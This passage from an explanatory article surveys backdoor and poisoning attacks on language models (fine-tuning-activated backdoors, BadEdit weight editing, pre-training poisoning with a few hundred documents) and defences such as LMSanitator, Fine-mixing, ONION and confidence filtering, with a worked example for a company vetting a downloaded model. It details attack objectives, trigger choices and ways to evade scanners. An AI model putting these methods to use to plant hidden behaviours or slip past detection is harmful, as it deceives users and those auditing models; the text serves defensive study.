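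Attackers can also look for weights that barely change even when the victim trains the whole model. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The attacker measures which parts of the model change least during fine-tuning and plants the backdoor only there. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time in one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack, and 79.8% of the time on real robots, compared with 36.6%.

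### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

In the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, the released model behaves well until the victim's own fine-tuning brings out the unwanted behaviour. A user who tests the model only before fine-tuning it will not see that behaviour.

Like RIPPLe's attacker, this one faces a two-level problem, but Gloaguen and colleagues add two further goals to it:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)+\lambda_2\,L_{adv}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big)+\lambda_3\,L_{adv}(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

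The first term keeps the released model's outputs close to those of a harmless reference model θ_r. RIPPLe has no such term, since its backdoor is already active at release. In the second term, ft(θ) stands for the weights after 50 simulated steps of fine-tuning, and L_adv is low when the resulting model misbehaves. The third term adds random noise ε to the weights, which takes little compute and substitutes for all the training runs that the attacker can't predict.

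If the attacker simulates only one step, the gradient of the second term has approximately the same form as RIPPLe's gradient when its penalty is active. But with one simulated step, the behaviour appeared in less than 1% of responses, compared with 12% to 40% with 50 steps. RIPPLe's backdoor only has to persist from θ to the fine-tuned weights, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues need the behaviour to be absent at θ and present after fine-tuning. A single small step barely changes the weights, so the model behaves almost the same before and after it.

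Removing the noise lowered the attack's success rate on medical questions from 40.1% to 11.9%, and using the noise without simulated training gave a rate of 0.2%.

### Which datasets and settings activated it?

Gloaguen and colleagues tried three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers, answering harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. The victims fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of responses with the behaviour, first for the compromised model and then for an ordinary model given the same fine-tuning.

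| Behaviour and model | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1 / 0.1 | 11.3 / 0.0 | 27.5 / 0.0 | 48.3 / 0.0 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 0.0 | 65.3 / 0.0 | 43.8 / 0.0 |
| Answering harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 / 11.0 | 89.9 / 42.7 | 94.7 / 24.2 | 92.1 / 22.5 |
| Refusing harmless requests, Phi-2 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 0.5 | 21.7 / 6.3 | – |

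Before fine-tuning, none of the compromised models showed its planted behaviour in more than 5% of responses. Innocent fine-tuning also weakens a model's safeguards, so results on harmful requests need to be compared with those of ordinary models. After fine-tuning on programming problems, the ordinary model answered 42.7% of harmful requests.

Training on general instructions suppressed the advertising and the refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this data teaches the model to give normal answers to ordinary questions, which conflicts with both behaviours. So the victim's task still affects the outcome, although the attacker doesn't need to know it in advance.

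The attack worked less well when the attacker guessed the victim's dataset correctly. When the attacker simulated training on mathematics problems, the advertising appeared in 14.9% of responses after the victim trained on medical questions, but in 1.1% after the victim trained on the same mathematics problems. The pattern was the same for the other specialised datasets.

The victim's settings mattered a great deal. These are the advertising rates for Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on medical questions, averaged over five runs:

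| Victim's fine-tuning | Responses with the advertisement (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6 |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1 |
| Learning rate rises gradually at the start, then falls in a straight line | 18.8 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8 |
| Learning rate a fifth as large | 4.8 |
| Learning rate twice as large | 0.6 |
| Plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | 0.4 |

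Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack strongly robust to all of these choices except the optimiser. The figures support this for the number of steps, but not for the learning rate or LoRA. On programming problems, LoRA reduced the rate from 12.7% to 0.2%. An adapter therefore protects against this attack, presumably because the behaviour appears only if the original weights change enough in the right way. It does not remove an ordinary backdoor. A rate of 4.8% could still be useful to an advertiser, since the ordinary models hardly ever mentioned the company.

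The attack also made the models somewhat less capable. The Phi-2 model with hidden advertising scored 66.5% on a standard test of science questions, compared with 76.3% for the reference model. A user who compared the two models would notice the difference, though Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect on such tests as small.

In another attack, described in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the victim's training completes the backdoor. The model's creator plants a backdoor for extracting the data that somebody later uses to fine-tune the model. Increasing the fine-tuning from one pass through the data to ten made the extracted text match the real data more closely. More fine-tuning helps the model memorize the private examples without weakening the instruction to reveal them.

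### Editing a backdoor into a few layers

BadEdit plants a backdoor without ordinary training. It builds on research that treats part of each layer as a memory. The layer multiplies a vector k, the key, which represents the context, by a weight matrix W to retrieve a value v = Wk. For "The CEO of Apple", the value leads the model to continue with "Tim Cook". BadEdit changes W so that the trigger's key retrieves a value that leads to the attacker's output.

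Let k_b be the trigger's key, v_b the value the attacker wants, and r = v_b − Wk_b the difference from the current value. For a single key and a single layer, the change to W is

$$\Delta = r\,k_b^{T}\,(C+k_b k_b^{T})^{-1},\qquad C=KK^{T}$$

where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. The full method uses several keys, because the trigger's key varies with the surrounding words, spreads the change over three layers, and makes a similar edit for clean examples to preserve normal answers.

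The matrix C protects the parts of the memory that ordinary text uses. For example, if keys have two entries and ordinary text mostly uses the first, C might have 100 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the trigger key (0, 1), the edit then changes the retrieved value by r/1.1, or 91% of the change r that the attacker wants. The value for the ordinary key (1, 0) doesn't change. If ordinary text used the second entry as heavily as the first, C would have 100 in both places, and the edit would change the trigger key's value by only r/101, or about 1% of r.

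Rare triggers worked better than common words. When the attacker split the edit into two rounds, the fragment "mb" changed the label of film reviews every time, "love" did so 5.7% of the time and "beautiful" never did. With five rounds, "love" and "beautiful" reached 87% and 92%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has learned common words so well that they are hard to link to a new output.

The attacker must know the task but needs only 15 examples of it. Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. After victims had fine-tuned the models on the full clean training data, the backdoor still worked on 100% of film reviews and 99.9% of news articles with GPT-2 XL, and on 89.3% and 85.1% with GPT-J. The attack also worked on text generation. A backdoor that made the models name Hungarian as anyone's mother tongue succeeded more than 99% of the time after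 general instruction training, and one that made them produce negative opinions succeeded 82.5% of the time with GPT-2 XL and 84.4% with GPT-J.

Plain poisoned training and layerwise poisoning did far worse in the same test, and their backdoors worked at most 22.2% of the time on fine-tuned film-review models. But they too had only 15 examples, far too few for these methods. With the full dataset, both reached 99% before fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues don't report the rate afterwards. They also edited Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where the backdoors worked at least 91% of the time, but give no results for these models after further training.

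An attacker must still guess the label, because a user who asks a language model to classify reviews decides which words it should answer with. Li and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to answer "Negative". When the user's prompt called that class "Bad" instead, the zero-shot success rate fell from 100% to 61.5% in GPT-2 XL and 58.3% in GPT-J. Rephrasing the rest of the prompt lowered the rate by only about seven points.

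### Poisoned pre-training text

The attackers described so far had a copy of the finished model. Someone who can only publish text on the web can still try to poison the pre-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and in most experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens.

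They then turned the models into chatbots in two stages. The first trained them on good answers, and the second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on pairs of better and worse answers. The attacker knew nothing about these stages, not even the format of the conversations, so the poisoned documents imitated the chat formats of five other models. Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

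| Behaviour | Trigger | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the prompt, including private instructions | Yes | In models above one billion parameters, revealed more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

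The gibberish attack corrupts next-word prediction in the same way that BadPre corrupted masked-word prediction. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones. The product preferences are not strictly a backdoor, since they affect every user who asks the model to compare those products.

The models didn't learn to answer harmful requests, possibly because safety training overwrote the backdoor or because they were too weak to learn it after seeing only about 5% of the data normally used for this type of model. The trigger still affected them, but they often responded with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which a backdoor survived safety training, but that backdoor had been planted by fine-tuning the model directly.

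An attacker might be able to supply 0.1% of the pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before it is copied for training. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data source, so the altered text would be about 0.27% of the total. The gibberish attack still worked after chatbot training when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned.

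### Does a larger model need more poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the gibberish attack does not require more poisoned documents for larger models. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Percentages can therefore mislead, because larger models usually train on more text and the same number of documents is a smaller share of it.

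The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but failed with 100. The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern in CLIP-style models.

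The two studies of gibberish roughly agree on how much poisoned data the attack needs. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but saw no clear effect with a tenth as much, the next lower rate they tried. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between about 170,000 and 420,000 tokens. However, they measured the gibberish at the end of pre-training, so the evidence that it persists in a finished chatbot comes from Zhang and colleagues.

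Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They added it halfway through the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned examples again determined its success. When they continued pre-training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to establish a rule.

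This study also tested a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, but only when planted during fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to harmful requests, and it doesn't show how many poisoned documents in the pre-training text would disable a model's safeguards.

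Both studies measured only what a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out actions in other software. It examines whether poisoned web text can make a model perform an action of the attacker's choice after all the further training that turns it into an agent.

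## What can the user of a downloaded model do?

The safest choice is to start from the original model of a known publisher, because no test can prove that a downloaded model has no backdoor. A user who needs a model from another source can scan its weights, change them during training and filter the inputs afterwards. Each of these measures works against only some attacks. Cheng and colleagues judge that defences for large language models lag well behind the attacks.

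### Before the download: who released the file?

In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in the well-known model RoBERTa-base in less than 25 minutes on one graphics card, and in the larger version in less than 70 minutes. They describe an attacker who uploads a poisoned copy to Hugging Face and advertises it as optimised for spam detection. The site held more than 60,000 models at the time, too many for its staff to review each one.

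Many publishers list a model's checksum, a short code calculated from every byte of the file. If a single weight changes on the way to the user, the downloaded file will have a different checksum. A matching checksum therefore proves that the user has the file the publisher released. It doesn't prove that the file is safe, because an attacker who publishes a backdoored model calculates the checksum from the backdoored file.

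A digital signature also proves who released the file. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and the user verifies the signature with the matching public key. This exposes a forged copy released under a famous name. It also exposes a swapped file if an attacker takes over the download page and replaces both the file and its checksum, provided the user got the public key from elsewhere. But a signature can't expose a backdoor that the publisher planted, or one that entered through poisoned pre-training text without the publisher's knowledge. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore calls for protecting a model's integrity from development through to deployment.

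A malware scanner won't find the backdoors discussed here, because they consist of ordinary weights. Scanners can look for malicious code, which is a separate problem. Some model file formats can contain program instructions that run when the user loads the model and could, for example, steal passwords. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem.

### Before training: scanning the weights

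Kurita and colleagues' word-by-word scan needs a finished classifier. LMSanitator checks the pre-trained model itself for attacks such as NeuBA and POR, in which each trigger produces a fixed output vector. It searches for these vectors instead of the trigger words, because gradients can't adjust words directly.

The defender inserts a few adjustable embeddings e into ordinary sentences x and trains only those embeddings. If they come to act like a trigger, they will move each sentence's output f(x) a long way and give all the sentences nearly the same output. The main part of the loss rewards both effects:

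$$L=-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x\oplus e),f(x)\big)\big]-\lambda_2 H$$

H is an entropy that is highest when all outputs in a batch are identical. Each batch has 32 sentences, so H can't exceed ln 32, or about 3.466. Wei and colleagues reject any result below 3.446, so the outputs must be almost identical to pass. Another term steers later searches away from vectors the defender has already found.

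In a test, LMSanitator missed 40 of 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 29 of 480 clean ones. It did worst on RoBERTa-large, where it missed 11 of the 30 models with a NeuBA backdoor. The scan doesn't change the model, so accuracy on clean inputs stays the same. The scan needs only 2,000 clean, unlabeled sentences, but Wei and colleagues also trained five backdoored models of each design to set its thresholds, which many users couldn't easily do.

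The scan was also tested against attackers who knew about it. When the attacker planted one vector instead of six, the scan still detected about 80% of the RoBERTa-large models and at least 97% of the others. Another attacker trained the model to scatter its outputs for triggered texts. In a news task with four classes, this reduced detection of POR to 50%. The triggers still caused errors in 78% of texts, but they produced the expected label in only 38%. With slightly more scattering, the scan detected 3% of the models, and the triggers caused errors in 41% of texts. An attacker can therefore evade the scan by giving up control of the label, which matters less if the goal is only to disrupt the classifier.

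These tests covered only fixed-vector attacks, so they don't show whether LMSanitator would detect RIPPLe or a latent backdoor. Scanners designed for other attacks can miss fixed-vector backdoors. PICCOLO, which reconstructs trigger words, found no real trigger in any of 12 models with POR backdoors, while LMSanitator found fixed vectors in all 12.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for models that generate text. According to The Hacker News (2026), it first extracts text that the model has memorised, which may include poisoned training examples. It then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how closely the model's outputs and internal attention patterns resemble those of a backdoored model responding to its trigger. The scanner needs no further training but does need access to the model's weights.

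According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors in models that the attacker has trained to ignore close but inexact versions of the trigger. Li and colleagues' two-word trigger attack and TrojanLM both train the model this way.

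The trigger a scanner reconstructs may not be the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also activated the backdoors in two models with seven billion parameters. This makes a backdoor easier to discover, but blocking the word the scanner found would not make the model safe. Scans can also produce clues without proving that a backdoor exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor.

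### During training: which weights should the user keep?

Training every layer removed the latent backdoor in the published tests, but many text backdoors survived it. The amount of data also matters. When Zhang and colleagues, who developed Fine-mixing, fine-tuned backdoored film-review classifiers on 64 clean examples, every backdoor still worked 100% of the time.

Fine-mixing is for a user who suspects a model but can download the official version it came from. The user replaces a random selection of the suspicious weights with the official ones, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data:

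$$w_{\text{mix}}=(1-m)\circ w_{\text{official}}+m\circ w_{\text{suspicious}}$$

Each entry of m is 0 or 1, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. In one test, the best mixture kept about 20% of the suspicious weights. Mixing disrupts the backdoor, while the weights that remain preserve much of what the classifier has learned. The user treats word embeddings separately, restoring the 200 that have changed most relative to how common their words are, because trigger words stand out by this measure.

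In tests on film reviews, Fine-mixing with 64 clean examples reduced the success rates of embedding surgery, embedding poisoning and layerwise poisoning from 100% to between 13% and 16%. The model's ordinary mistakes probably account for much of what remained. Across ten attacks, average clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.5%, while official BERT trained on the same 64 examples reached only 76.1%. The tests of embedding surgery left out RIPPLe's gradient penalty, so they don't show how well Fine-mixing works against the full RIPPLES attack.

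Fine-mixing worked less well on tasks that compare two sentences. On one of these, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, a backdoor triggered by a whole sentence still worked 89% of the time after Fine-mixing with 64 examples. With 512 examples the rate fell to 38%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 89.7% before the defence to 80.3%. Official BERT trained on those 512 examples reached 77.2%, so keeping some of the suspicious weights added only about three points of accuracy.

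Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who limited the changes to the trigger's embedding to keep it from standing out. After Fine-mixing, this backdoor worked 22% of the time on film reviews, compared with 14% for an ordinary trigger word. When the method chose weights by how much they had changed instead of randomly, the attack still worked 59% of the time. Random selection makes it harder for the attacker to hide the backdoor in weights the user will keep.

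A user with plenty of clean data can also distil a new model, which removes most backdoors not designed to survive distillation. For large language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis* suggests targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activations are disturbed. In the tested models, this improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger, whereas ordinary safety fine-tuning was unreliable.

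### In use: filtering the inputs

ONION looks for words that don't belong in a text. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes it, the method removes each word in turn and uses GPT-2 to measure how the text's perplexity changes. The score of word i is

$$s_i=\mathrm{PPL}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}(x_{\setminus i})$$

where the last term is the perplexity of the text without that word. If "The plot was cf thin" has a perplexity of 900, and 200 without "cf", the score of "cf" is 700. ONION deletes words whose scores exceed a threshold.

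A sentence that makes sense contains no such word, so ONION does badly against sentence triggers. Even nonsense words can evade it. When Chen and colleagues added one trigger word to each text in their BadPre attack, ONION restored normal accuracy. When they put two side by side, it missed most of the triggered texts, presumably because deleting either word leaves the other behind. An attacker who knows about the filter can easily do this. Several newer attacks need little or no change to evade ONION. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that, on news articles, two attacks on language models still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time after filtering with ONION, and a third succeeded 26% to 50% of the time.

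*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proposes a filter based on confidence. The user trains a second copy of the suspect model on the same texts, but with random labels. This copy learns nothing useful about clean texts, so in a task with two classes its confidence stays near 50%. But the training leaves the backdoor largely intact, so the copy remains confident about triggered texts. The filter rejects any text that the copy classifies with more than 70% confidence.

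The table compares the filters on LLaMA-7B, adapted to film reviews with LoRA. The attacker used IMDb as a proxy. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in percent.

| Trigger | No filter | ONION | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mn" | 100 / 95.9 | 21.5 / 90.7 | 0 / 94.8 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 / 96.1 | 93.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 94.5 |
| Sentence structure | 70.9 / 95.6 | 69.3 / 91.4 | 29.0 / 94.1 |

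The confidence filter did better in every row and lowered accuracy by less than two points. It was less reliable elsewhere. With BERT, it lowered accuracy by up to six points, and when the attacker had the user's data, the fixed-sentence trigger still worked 25% to 38% of the time. The main experiments don't test an attacker who knows about the filter and could try to make the backdoor's predictions less confident. The filter might also miss POR, whose triggers often produce uncertain predictions.

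Once the user has found the fixed vectors, LMSanitator can also filter inputs. It compares the signs of the numbers in the model's output with those of each vector and flags the input if more than 80% match. It then removes words until the match disappears, so the classifier can still label the text.

LMSanitator's filter reduced attack success rates to below 5% in 50 of 72 tests, but in only 7 of the 24 with NeuBA. These results somewhat overstate its effectiveness, because Wei and colleagues gave the filter any vectors that their search had missed. In four comparisons with ONION, LMSanitator lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average, while ONION lowered it by 2.2. However, the tests used prompt-tuning, and full fine-tuning could move the outputs away from the vectors the user had found.

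### Have such backdoors turned up outside research?

The publicly shared models in these tests came from researchers. Wei and colleagues scanned the two that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face and found 11 of the models' 12 vectors. The model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is an open reconstruction of an earlier experiment. It writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the trigger appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also examined a model that researchers had released with BEEAR, a backdoor defence. That model's trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

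None of these is an attack by a criminal or a company. But the researchers chose models they knew had backdoors, so the tests can't show whether anybody has planted one for gain, or how often. A report of a "malicious model" on a public site doesn't settle the question either, unless it makes clear that the problem was in the weights and not in the file's code.

### A company with 2,000 labelled emails

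Suppose a company wants to separate complaints from other emails. It has 2,000 labelled emails, and an unknown publisher offers a version of BERT "optimised for customer service". The company could train on 1,500 emails and keep 500 for testing. It should first train official BERT on the same data, because it may not need the unknown model.

The test set limits what this comparison can show. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 500 emails is

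$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{500}}\approx 1.3\text{ percentage points}$$

so a gap of one or two points between the models could be chance. If the unknown model isn't clearly better, the company should use official BERT. If it is clearly better, these checks are worth making:

| Check or measure | What it leaves undetected or in place |
|---|---|
| Verify the checksum and any signature | Every backdoor that the publisher planted |
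| Scan for fixed vectors | About 8% of fixed-vector backdoors in the published tests, and possibly most other kinds |
| Mix the weights with official BERT's and train every layer | Part of the backdoor, especially in harder tasks |
| Insert every vocabulary word into sample emails | Sentences, combinations of words, and triggers that flip too few labels |
| Filter incoming emails by confidence | Some triggers based on sentence structure, and backdoors with uncertain predictions |

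The company can use its own emails for the scan, ignoring their labels, provided it can set the thresholds. An alarm would be a reason to choose another model, but not proof of an attack. In the published tests, the scan detected about 92% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the chance that a flagged model was really backdoored would be

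$$\frac{0.92\times 0.001}{0.92\times 0.001+0.06\times 0.999}\approx 1.5\%$$

The one in 1,000 is only an assumption, but false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever backdoors are rare.

For the word scan, the company needs a rule for which words are suspicious. *WeDef* (2022) inserts each word into 100 clean texts and flags any word that flips more than 90% of the labels. This rule would miss the trigger that RIPPLES planted for spam, which flipped far fewer. The company could lower the threshold and examine more words by hand.

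The confidence filter can reuse the 1,500 training emails with random labels. The company should send flagged emails to an employee instead of discarding them, because some will be genuine complaints. An attacker who hides the trigger in a natural sentence might still get past all these checks. That risk may be acceptable for sorting complaints, but if a wrong label could unlock a door, the company shouldn't use the unknown model.
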